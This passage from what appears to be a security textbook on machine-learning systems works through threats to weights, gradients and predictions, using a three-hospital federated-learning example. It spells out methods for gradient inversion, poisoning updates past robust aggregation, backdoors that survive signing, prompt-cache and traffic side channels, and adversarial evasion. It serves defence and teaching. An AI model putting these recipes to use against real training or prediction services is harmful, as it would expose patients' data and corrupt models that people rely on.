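To sign a model, the publisher runs the file through a hash function, which gives a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The publisher then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the publisher signed.

Checking the signature detects a checkpoint altered by a backup service or a file swapped by an intruder on a download site, but not a backdoor trained in before signing. The backdoor is part of the weights, so the publisher's fingerprint includes it and the signature is valid. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but an honest publisher may unknowingly vouch for a poisoned model.

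In the hospital system, the university's signature on each round's weights doesn't protect against the university itself, which could alter the weights before signing them. The signature is still useful if the hospitals compare fingerprints of the weights they receive, because the university then can't send hospital C a different version unnoticed. An old checkpoint with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the signature should cover a version number, and servers should refuse older versions unless an authorised person approves them.

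A provenance record covers more of a model's history than a signature does. It lists the starting weights, the data, the training program and the people who ran it, ideally with a signature at each stage. Like a signature, it can't detect a backdoor, but if someone later finds that a labelling firm was dishonest, the operator can look up every model that used the firm's data.

### Losing the weights

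An intruder who deletes checkpoints, or encrypts them for ransom, may do no immediate damage to a training run, because each data-parallel worker has the current weights in memory. But when the run next stops, which in a large cluster may be only hours later, the operator has to go back to the last surviving checkpoint and repeat the work done since. The cluster example gives the cost.

Saving the weights alone isn't enough to resume training properly. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at four bytes per average, these add 560 GB to the 140 GB of weights. An operator with only the weights can still serve the model, but would have to rebuild the averages to train it further.

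Federated systems are less at risk of losing their weights because every participant has a copy, which also makes the weights hard to keep secret. If the university loses its server and its backups, any of the three hospitals can return the weights from the last round. A company that trains alone needs separate, tested backups of its weights, just as it does for its training data.

#### Going back to a good version

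Recovering from altered weights requires a copy saved before the alteration. Suppose the university saves the weights every week and keeps the last four copies. Someone tampers with the model in week 3, and the university finds out in week 10. The copies from weeks 7 to 10 all descend from the altered model, so none of them is safe. Also keeping one copy a month for a year would take little extra storage and would probably have preserved a clean copy.

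The university must also know which copy is clean. Accuracy tests won't reveal this if the alteration was a backdoor, so the university has to work out when the tampering happened, and the provenance record is the best place to look. The good training from later weeks must then be repeated. If the server deleted the hospitals' updates after use, as it should for confidentiality, it can't replay them, and the hospitals must train those rounds again.

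Finally, the older version has to replace the altered one everywhere. A hospital that misses the message will keep using the altered weights to diagnose patients.

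## Attacks on gradients

In the three-hospital system, the university receives hospital A's update in every round. It may be able to reconstruct A's training examples from that update, an attack called gradient inversion. For the simplest kind of model, the reconstruction requires only one division.

### Recovering an input by division

Take one unit of a network, which multiplies two inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias:

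$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Let $\delta$ be the error signal, the rate at which the model's error rises as $z$ rises. A small increase in $w_1$ raises $z$ by $x_1$ times as much, while an increase in $b$ raises $z$ by exactly the same amount. The three entries of the gradient are therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \delta x_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \delta x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

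Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.9) and the error signal is 0.5. The client sends gradients of 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the input, (0.2, 0.9). If the unit had no bias, the server would still learn the ratio of the two inputs, 2 to 9, but not their size.

Clients usually average their gradients over a batch of examples. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing the averaged weight gradient by the averaged bias gradient then gives a mixture of the inputs, each weighted by its share of the total error signal. For example, if a batch contains the inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1), with error signals of 0.5 and 0.25, the averaged gradient is (0.15, 0.2375) for the weights and 0.375 for the bias. Dividing gives about (0.40, 0.63), which matches neither input.

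Other units in the same layer produce different mixtures of the same inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) points out that the number of independent mixtures usually reveals the batch size. Diana and colleagues cite attacks that separate batches of up to 200 examples in this way, if each example has more values than the batch has examples. In a batch of 32, X-rays with 50,000 pixels meet this condition, but patient records with 20 fields don't.

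The division works only on a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input. Most image models begin with other kinds of layer, so dividing the gradients of a later fully connected layer recovers the model's internal features rather than the pixels.

### Matching the gradient of a deeper network

For deeper networks, the attacker searches for an image that would have produced the same gradient:

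1. Work out the image's label, which the gradient of the last layer often reveals.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Run it through the model and compute its gradient.
4. Compare this with the client's gradient and change the pixels slightly to bring the two closer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically about 10,000 times.

If $g^*$ is the client's gradient and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the guess $x$, a common version minimises

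$$1 - \frac{g(x)\cdot g^*}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert} + \lambda V(x)$$

The first two terms measure how much the gradients differ in direction. $V(x)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the search favour smooth images over speckled ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. The server can run this attack without breaking the protocol, because it already has the weights and the update.

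Larger batches and higher-resolution images make the search harder. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the reconstruction error, one part of which grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels. Going from one image to 16 multiplies that part by four, and going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies it by seven. The proof assumes a much better-behaved search problem than deep networks usually present, so these factors are only a rough guide.

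The search also gets harder as training proceeds, because the gradients of different examples become more alike. *CENSOR* (2025) finds that the threat is mostly in the first few passes through the data. It also notes that most existing attacks had been evaluated only at the start of training, when the model's weights are random.

#### Several local steps

After one step of plain gradient descent, the server can recover the gradient by subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by the step size. After several steps, the same calculation gives a sum of gradients, each computed at different weights. The server has only the weights from the start and the end. If hospital A has 4,500 X-rays and trains in batches of 32, one pass through them takes 141 steps, and all 4,500 images contribute to the update.

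Guo and colleagues found that ordinary federated averaging, with its several local steps, resists gradient inversion. Newer methods are weakening that protection. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) approximates the unseen local steps by evaluating gradients at several points instead of one. Its method reconstructed images better than the strongest earlier method on two standard sets of small images. An operator can therefore expect local steps to make the attack harder, but not to prevent it reliably.

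### Results under realistic conditions

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest negative results. The attacker was an honest-but-curious server with nearly every advantage, including a single image per update, one local step and knowledge of the label. Of the five modern image classifiers attacked at 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors leaked nothing recognisable under normal training.

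Small design choices made a large difference to how much private data the gradients leaked. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, with the same depth and width. The version that normalises values before each convolution (the operation that scans an image for patterns) leaked recognisable images from batches of 16 small photographs, while the version that normalises them afterwards did not. An analyst therefore can't judge the risk from a model's size or age.

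These results don't settle the question for the three hospitals. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting, and they warn that small networks for medical images resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also excluded attackers who use a model trained on similar images to fill in missing detail.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies an attacker who has a pre-trained image generator and targets clients that train only a small set of weights added to a large model. It presents reconstructions from batches of 4 and 16 images, and of faces at 128 × 128 pixels, after a single local step. These results need careful reading because a generator can produce a convincing face that is not the client's. Guo and colleagues found that attacks that search only the generator's inputs recover the general content of an image but not the original.

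Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, report a successful attack that used no generator. They reconstructed 100 synthetic microscope images of computer chips and judged even the worst reconstruction recognisable. The average structural similarity to the originals was 0.29, where 1 means identical. Valadi and colleagues scored one of their failures at 0.34, since matching colours and blurred shapes also raise the score. The two scores are not directly comparable, but they show why an analyst should look at the images too. A chip layout consists of a few simple shapes, so a poor reconstruction may still reveal the design.

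Lee and colleagues also tested the attack on updates computed from only one image, which made it easier than it would have been in their training experiment, where each client had ten images.

Estimates of the risk from gradient inversion affect real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model's weights might expose patients' information through gradient inversion, and the pilot was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for images don't apply to it.

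### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can make inversion much easier by choosing the weights it sends out. Many networks use units that output zero when their weighted sum is negative, and an example that leaves such a unit at zero adds nothing to that unit's gradient. The server can therefore use the weights to control which examples contribute to each unit's gradient.

For the earlier batch with inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1), suppose the server gives two units the same weights but different biases. Unit 1 responds when the first value is above 0.1, so it responds to both records. Unit 2 responds only when the first value is above 0.5, so it responds only to the second record. The server also sets the later layers so that each record's error signal is the same at both units.

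| | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of unit 1 (both records) | 0.15 | 0.2375 | 0.375 |
| Gradient of unit 2 (second record only) | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Dividing the difference by its last entry gives (0.2, 0.9), the first record. With 1,000 units, the server can sort the records into nearly 1,000 slices per round, and in the next round it can split any slice that still contains several records.

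Diana and colleagues added a test that lets the server check whether a slice contains exactly one record. Their attack recovered all 2,048 records of a census dataset within 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, and after four it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, which the attacker couldn't tell apart. In this experiment, each client used a fully connected network, computed one gradient over all its data, and accepted the server's weights without checking them.

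Guo and colleagues consider attacks by malicious servers impractical because clients can detect the altered model. Diana and colleagues argue that their attack is harder to detect, since the later layers can have realistic-looking weights. But in the version they describe, every unit in the first layer has the same weights, which a client could easily check for. A client could also test the model on its own data before training. This would be less useful in the first rounds, when a model from an honest server performs badly too.

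Secure aggregation doesn't fully solve this problem. *ARES* (2026) describes LOKI, an attack in which the server sends each client a differently altered model so that the clients' gradients don't mix in the sum. The hospitals can prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the weights they receive. But if the server sends every hospital the same altered weights, the fingerprints match, and the sum has the same form as a gradient over one large batch. The server might still recover a record, but without knowing which hospital it came from.

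Guo and colleagues recommend using more complex networks, larger batches and several local steps, and checking every model the server sends. They suggest that users who do this need not worry about current attacks, which was optimistic given the methods published since. Differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal about one record, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Model poisoning and robust aggregation

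Model poisoning does not require false training examples, because a malicious client can send any numbers as its update. Suppose nine clients send an update of 0.10 for some weight and a tenth sends −5. The average is (0.90 − 5) / 10 = −0.41, so one client has reversed the direction of the update to that weight. The tenth client can make the average equal any number $v$ by sending $10v - 0.90$.

Such a large update is easy to notice if anyone inspects the updates. Chen and colleagues found that scaling updates up can also significantly reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, and they argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid it.

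Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that a few bad updates can't move far. Here are four common rules, applied to the same ten updates:

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shrinks every update longer than a fixed limit, here 0.20, down to that limit, then averages | 0.07 |
| Median | Sorts the values for each weight and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two | 0.10 |
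| Trimmed mean | Drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values for each weight, here with $k = 1$, and averages the rest | 0.10 |
| Krum | Scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and keeps only the one with the lowest score | 0.10 |

Norm clipping scales down any update whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the server averages ten single-number updates, of which one is a malicious −5 and the other nine sum to 0.90. Clipping turns the −5 into −0.20, so the average is (0.90 − 0.20) / 10 = 0.07. The malicious update still counts, but it can shift the average by at most 0.02, a tenth of the limit. Clipping takes little compute and tolerates differences between honest updates, but a limit that is too low also slows honest training.

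The median stays close to the honest values as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. The trimmed mean averages more of the honest values, but it fails if there are more attackers than the server allowed for. For example, suppose two of ten clients send −5 and the rest send 0.10. If the server trims one value from each end ($k = 1$), one −5 remains and the result is (7 × 0.10 − 5) / 8 = −0.54.

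Krum compares whole updates instead of one weight at a time. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. In this example, each update is compared with its seven nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 0 because seven others are identical to it, while the malicious one scores 7 × 5.1², or about 182. Krum needs more than $2f + 2$ clients, so three hospitals can't use it to guard against even one malicious member, although they can use the median.

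In their basic form, the last three rules weight every client equally. An attacker therefore gains nothing by claiming a false number of examples, but gains more from fake clients, because an attacker who registers enough phones can outvote the honest clients.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

Honest updates vary, even between hospitals with similar patients. Suppose nine such hospitals send 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on up to 0.18, with an average of 0.10. A malicious tenth hospital sends 0.02. No rule can reject this update as an outlier, because an honest hospital sent the same number. Both the median and the trimmed mean fall from 0.10 to 0.09.

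If the hospitals' patients differ more, the honest updates might run from −0.30 to 0.50 in steps of 0.10, still averaging 0.10. The attacker can then send −0.30 without standing out, and both rules give 0.05 instead of 0.10. The attacker shifts the result five times as far as before because the honest updates are spread five times as widely.

A Little Is Enough, one of the attacks in Chen and colleagues' test software, uses this principle. The attackers use the clients they control to estimate the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates. For each weight, they send $\mu - z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that some honest updates lie further from the average. Each change is slight, but the attackers apply it to every weight in every round they join. An attacker with a single client has to guess $\sigma$, so the attack suits a group better.

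Differences between clients' data also cause robust aggregation rules to reject honest clients. If hospitals A, B and C send 0.10, 0.12 and −0.30 because only C treats infants, the median is 0.10, and it would be the same if C had sent any other number below 0.10. The model may then learn little about infants, as if C had left. Dang and colleagues conclude from the literature that these differences undermine robust aggregation, as do Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*.

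Dang and colleagues list bucketing as one partial remedy. The server puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging pairs of independent updates reduces their standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4, so outliers are easier to see. However, a bad update also contaminates the update it is paired with, so if one update in ten is bad, about one pair in five is affected.

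None of these rules reliably stops a backdoor, because an attacker can spread the necessary changes over many weights and several rounds.

### Delaying or stopping a round

A synchronous cluster needs all its workers at every step. If each of 1,000 workers is present 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the share of steps with all of them present is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

To raise the chance that all workers are present from 37% to 99%, each worker would have to be present 99.999% of the time. Failures often come in groups, as when a broken switch disconnects a whole rack, so all workers are present somewhat more often than the formula predicts. The Llama 3 run stopped about every three hours, but that is only one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years of running a single GPU.

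An attacker can hold up the rest of the workers by slowing one down (making it a straggler), without disconnecting it. If 999 workers finish each step in one second and the last takes three, the 999 spend two thirds of their time waiting. The operator may find it hard to tell sabotage from an overheating processor or a busy network link.

The usual remedy is to continue without the last few workers. In the example above, at least 995 of the 1,000 workers are present in 99.9% of steps. The remedy works well in a cluster where each worker has a random share of the data. In a federated system, slow clients may have different data from fast ones, so a server that always leaves out old phones trains the model only on data from people with newer ones.

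#### Dropouts under secure aggregation

When a client drops out during secure aggregation, its masks no longer cancel. If client A adds 1,000 to its contribution and client B drops out before subtracting 1,000 from its own, the server can't use A's number. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol gives the other clients pieces of the secrets behind each mask, so that the server can remove the mask with their help if enough of them remain. If too many clients leave, the server has to abandon the round. An attacker who controls enough of the clients in a group can cause this every time by having them join and then leave late.

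#### Invalid values

A single invalid number can ruin an update. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for results such as infinity minus infinity, and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. If one worker sends NaN as the gradient for one weight, the all-reduce copies it to every worker, and the next step usually spreads it through the whole model. This can also happen by accident. The largest number in the common 16-bit format is 65,504, so two gradients of 40,000 add up to infinity, which can then produce NaN.

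Under the filing rule, a client that sends NaN on purpose breaches integrity first, although the final harm is that training stops. Each worker or server should check that every value is finite before adding it to the total. Norm clipping does not replace this check, because the norm of an update that contains NaN is also NaN. The test "NaN > limit" evaluates to false, so code that clips only when the norm exceeds the limit lets the update through.

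#### Interrupted exchanges

An all-reduce is a fixed sequence of messages. If one worker fails partway through, its neighbours wait for a message that never arrives, and soon all the other workers are waiting too, usually until a time limit expires. With 1,000 GPUs and a ten-minute limit, each interruption wastes about 167 GPU-hours, not counting the work the operator has to repeat from the last checkpoint.

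Anyone who can stop one process or cut one connection can hold up the entire job, and do it again after each restart. Shorter time limits, spare machines and frequent checkpoints reduce the time lost. Some systems can also form a new group without the failed worker. They must first check that the remaining copies of the weights match, because some workers may have applied the last update while others haven't.

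### Secure aggregation against inspection

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the ten updates in the earlier example, −4.1. The sum doesn't show whether one client sent −5 or all ten sent −0.41, and the server can't use it to calculate a median or a Krum score. Protecting the confidentiality of gradients in this way therefore removes the main defence of their integrity. An all-reduce causes a similar problem in a cluster, because machines pass on running totals instead of separate updates.

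One solution is for each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within a fixed limit, which reveals nothing else about the update. With a limit of 0.20, the client couldn't get −5 accepted and could lower the average only to 0.07. The proof must cover the same numbers that the client adds to the sum, or the client could prove one update and send another. These proofs enforce limits set in advance but don't stop an attack that uses updates within the range of honest ones.

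Another approach is to run secure aggregation in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. In the example, five random pairs produce four averages of 0.10 and one of −2.45, and the median is 0.10. The arithmetic is the same as in bucketing, but here the groups also provide privacy. Larger groups hide each client's update better but are more likely to contain a malicious client. If 5% of clients are malicious, about 40% of groups of 10 contain at least one, as do 64% of groups of 20, so the median is no longer safe with groups of 20. For most groups of 100 to contain no malicious clients, less than 0.7% of all clients can be malicious.

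Trusted hardware allows the most thorough inspection. The server runs the aggregation inside a protected part of a processor, which is designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its memory. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running, which clients can check before they send anything. The program can apply any rule to inspect each update and release only the result. This protection depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken such hardware before.

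A fourth option is to split each update between two servers so that neither can read it alone. The servers could in principle compute a median together, but this takes much more communication than a sum. *FuSeFL*, which uses two servers, leaves poisoning out of scope. It also hides the model from the clients, so they can't check whether a server has altered the weights. It avoids this problem only by assuming that the servers follow the protocol.

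| Approach | What the system can check | Main cost | Whom the participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with each update | Limits fixed in advance, such as a maximum length | More computing and data for every client, growing with the number of weights | No new party, if the cryptography is sound |
| Grouped aggregation | Group averages, by any robust rule | Less privacy, and the loss of honest updates that share a group with a bad one | Whoever assigns the groups, who could surround one client with accomplices |
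| Trusted hardware | Every update, by any rule | Special processors and slower computation | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Two servers | Every update in principle, but only sums cheaply | A second operator and far more communication | The two operators, not to share what they hold |

Three hospitals are too few for grouped aggregation, since any group small enough to inspect would contain only one hospital. Proofs suit them better, because each hospital has proper servers and the university only needs to limit the length of each update and the number of images each hospital may claim. The hospitals can also test each new model on their own X-rays before accepting it. This doesn't require anyone to see individual updates, but if accuracy falls, it won't show which hospital was responsible.

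## Attacks on predictions

In this threat model, a prediction includes the query that a caller sends and the answer that the service returns. A prediction is confidential if only the caller and the service can read the query and the answer. It has integrity if the caller gets the answer that the intended model would give if nobody had tampered with the input, the model or the answer. It is available if the answer arrives in time to be useful.

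Membership inference and model extraction also use the prediction service, but they belong in the rows for training data and weights.

### Stored queries and answers

The easiest way to read other people's predictions is to find where the operator stores them. In January 2025, within minutes of starting to look, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. The database contained chat histories (Fortune, 2025).

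A login page may not be enough to protect users' conversations, because the service must also check which records each logged-in user may read. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes an app called Chat & Ask AI, which passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A configuration error let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read the app's storage. The researcher who discovered this had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could access.

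In the Chat & Ask AI case, data leaked from a store that an intruder could reach without going through the companies that ran the models. A threat-model diagram showing only the model and its user would have omitted that store.

Deleting logs quickly limits how much data a leak can expose but doesn't prevent the leak. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an unsecured database that held only two to seven days of logs from three apps. New prompts kept arriving, so an intruder could have continued collecting them. The logs also included access tokens, which can let a thief pose as the user.

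### Shared caches

A language model computes intermediate values for every token of a prompt before it starts to answer. To save work, many services cache these values. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them and answers sooner. When several customers share a cache, one customer can therefore infer from a fast answer that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

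In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. The researchers compared the response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes.

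An attacker still has to guess the victim's prompt, which is easiest when most of the text is predictable, as in a form with one unknown name. The attacker's guess also enters the cache, so repeating the query to get a clearer reading measures the attacker's prompt instead of the victim's.

Separating the caches by account works only if each account belongs to one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers that separate their caches by account, both directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many providers. OpenRouter sent the requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's users as one customer.

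Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts when he sent requests directly to the providers. Through the gateway, Groq's usage data showed cached text in every cross-account test, and Fireworks answered measurably faster. The evidence for OpenAI is much weaker, because only 4.8% of requests showed a cache hit, against the study's threshold of 50%. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey demonstrated the leak with random prompts and did not recover any real user's text.

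Bigger models leak more through a shared cache because they take longer to process a prompt, which makes a cache hit easier to recognise. In *Mirage* (2026), one attack succeeded 92.4% of the time against a 14-billion-weight model and 6.2% of the time against a much smaller one. The paper's defence reduced the success rate to at most 0.2% while still letting honest users share the cache. Giving each user a separate cache is simpler, but the operator then has to repeat some computation.

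### The size and timing of encrypted answers

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. With the ciphers most websites use, the encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant. Suppose a hospital's model returns either "pneumonia" or "healthy". The first word is two letters longer, so anyone who can see the encrypted traffic can tell which answer the doctor received. Padding both answers to the same length solves this.

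Chatbots are harder to protect because they send answers a few tokens at a time as the model writes them, so an eavesdropper sees a long series of message sizes and the times between messages. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial language models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic.

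Each classifier's score is its average precision across different levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Those scores come from a test in which the target topic was common. McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and estimated 100% precision at 5–20% recall for 17 models. Their test set was too small to establish this. In a million such conversations, about 100 would be about the topic, and at 10% recall the eavesdropper would catch 10. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be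 as high as 3 in 11,716 at 95% confidence, or about 256 per million conversations. Precision would then be about 4%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are extrapolations, and they found that the attack improved with more training data.

According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections by the time the research came out. The usual protection adds random text of varying length to each message. In a test on GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, this reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft does not consider the remaining risk practical. Sending tokens in batches of five, or mixing in fake messages, reduced the score by similar amounts on OpenAI's version of the model. Users can avoid most of the leak by asking for the whole answer at once, although its total length remains visible.

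In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering. They identified with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as writing code or summarising, compared with 17% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server and assumed that the eavesdropper knew all the possible answers and could tell where each exchange began and ended, so the conditions were simpler than those on a real network.

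### How small changes add up

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong prediction. The alteration can be too small for a person to see because a model adds up the effects of thousands of tiny changes.

Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, so the model receives 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear model multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount, so all the effects point the same way. The score rises by

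$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{1}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 0.59$$

where 0.001 is the average size of a weight. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, this raises the probability of "cat" from 40% to 55%. With four levels instead of one, the score rises by 2.36, enough to turn 10% into 54%.

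The attacker needs to change each input in the right direction. Random changes of one level mostly cancel, and if every weight has a size of 0.001, they typically move the score by only about 0.0015.

Deep networks aren't linear, but they behave roughly like linear models over very small changes. The attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. The simplest method takes one step:

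$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. After each one, it reduces any pixel change larger than $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and recalculates the gradient.

Cameras rarely capture such faint changes well enough for the attack to work, so attackers who can alter only the physical scene use larger, visible changes, such as the printed eyeglass frames and road-sign stickers that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

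### Three ways to find the direction

#### With the weights

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the gradient directly from the weights. Every hospital in the three-hospital system has the weights, so an employee at hospital B can design an altered X-ray that fools hospital A's copy of the model. Someone still has to get the image into A's archive.

#### With a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a different model to design an altered input, hoping that it also fools the target. This often works because models trained for similar tasks learn similar patterns. The service running the target can't detect the preparation because it happens on the other model, and the attacker may need to query the target only once.

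Attacks transfer less reliably to commercial models, which, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), differ more from the substitutes that attackers can obtain. The paper strengthens its attack by using several substitutes and varying the image during the search. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an earlier attack that alters both a picture and its caption, then asks the target whether they match. The attack succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano, 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

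Newer models still make such mistakes. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. The examples were selected, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

#### With queries

An attacker who can see confidence scores can also estimate the gradient by asking. For each input, the attacker raises the value by a small amount $h$, queries the model, lowers it by $h$ from the original and queries again. The slope for input $i$ is approximately

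$$\frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $s$ is the score and $e_i$ means that only input $i$ changes. A full gradient takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. At ten queries a second, that is over eight hours for one step of the attack.

The attacker rarely needs the full gradient. If each 8 × 8 block of pixels changes together, the image has only 2,352 adjustable values and the estimate takes 4,704 queries. However, pixels in a block can then no longer change in different directions, so the attack is weaker for the same $\epsilon$. Other methods change all the inputs at once in a random direction, measure the slope along it with two queries, and average the results over several directions. The resulting rough gradient can be enough, because the attacker only has to move the score far enough to change the label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically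 need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Hiding the confidence scores slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and blend it with the original. With ten queries, each halving the remaining range, the attacker can locate the blend at which the label changes, accurate to about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then moves along the boundary between the two labels towards the original, keeping the wrong label.

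### How robust current models are

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. This helps considerably, but attackers still often succeed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 models trained this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, the models labelled 73.1% of unaltered images correctly, and 46.7% when a white-box attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

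The most robust of these models, MeanSparse Swin-L, scored 78.8% on ordinary images and 62.1% under attack. The attack therefore made about a fifth of the model's correct answers wrong. An ordinary model usually scores close to zero in the same test.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 30 models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than models of the same design trained without it. In a hospital, those extra mistakes could easily do more harm than an attack that few people have the access to carry out.

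Measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one model kept 48.4% accuracy against 100 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.4% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that defeated 13 published defences by adapting the attack to each one. Tests against standard attacks alone are therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

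Evidence for models that combine images and text is less standardised. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) made Granite-Vision-3.2-2B give the attacker's chosen answer over 45% of the time when larger changes were allowed, but made Phi-3.5-Vision do so only about 2% of the time.

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee of robustness rather than a test score. The server adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the label the model predicts most often. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no alteration below a calculated size can change the result. Running 100 copies takes about 100 times as much computation as one copy, and the guarantee doesn't cover a large sticker or a cropped image.

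### Changing the answer afterwards

An attacker who can alter the model's answer on its way to the user does not need an evasion attack. If the model returns "pneumonia", a program that controls the display or the patient record can replace it with "healthy". This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

Encrypted connections protect the answer only between their two ends. Many services decrypt traffic at a gateway, and anyone who controls the gateway can change what passes through it. They could also send the query to a cheaper model and present its answer as coming from the model the customer paid for. Answers can also be altered in storage. Malwarebytes points out that anyone who finds an unsecured database may be able to change its contents as well as read them.

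The attacker may not need to edit individual answers. If the hospital's software reports pneumonia when the model's probability is above 0.5, a single edit to a settings file could raise that threshold to 0.95. This would hide most uncertain cases without changing the model.

The model server can sign each answer so that the user's software can detect later changes. The signature should cover the answer, the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the input. Without the fingerprint, an attacker could attach the signed answer "healthy" from one patient's X-ray to another's. The software that applies the threshold also needs protection, because it acts after the signature check. A signature doesn't help against evasion, since the server would sign the wrong answer.

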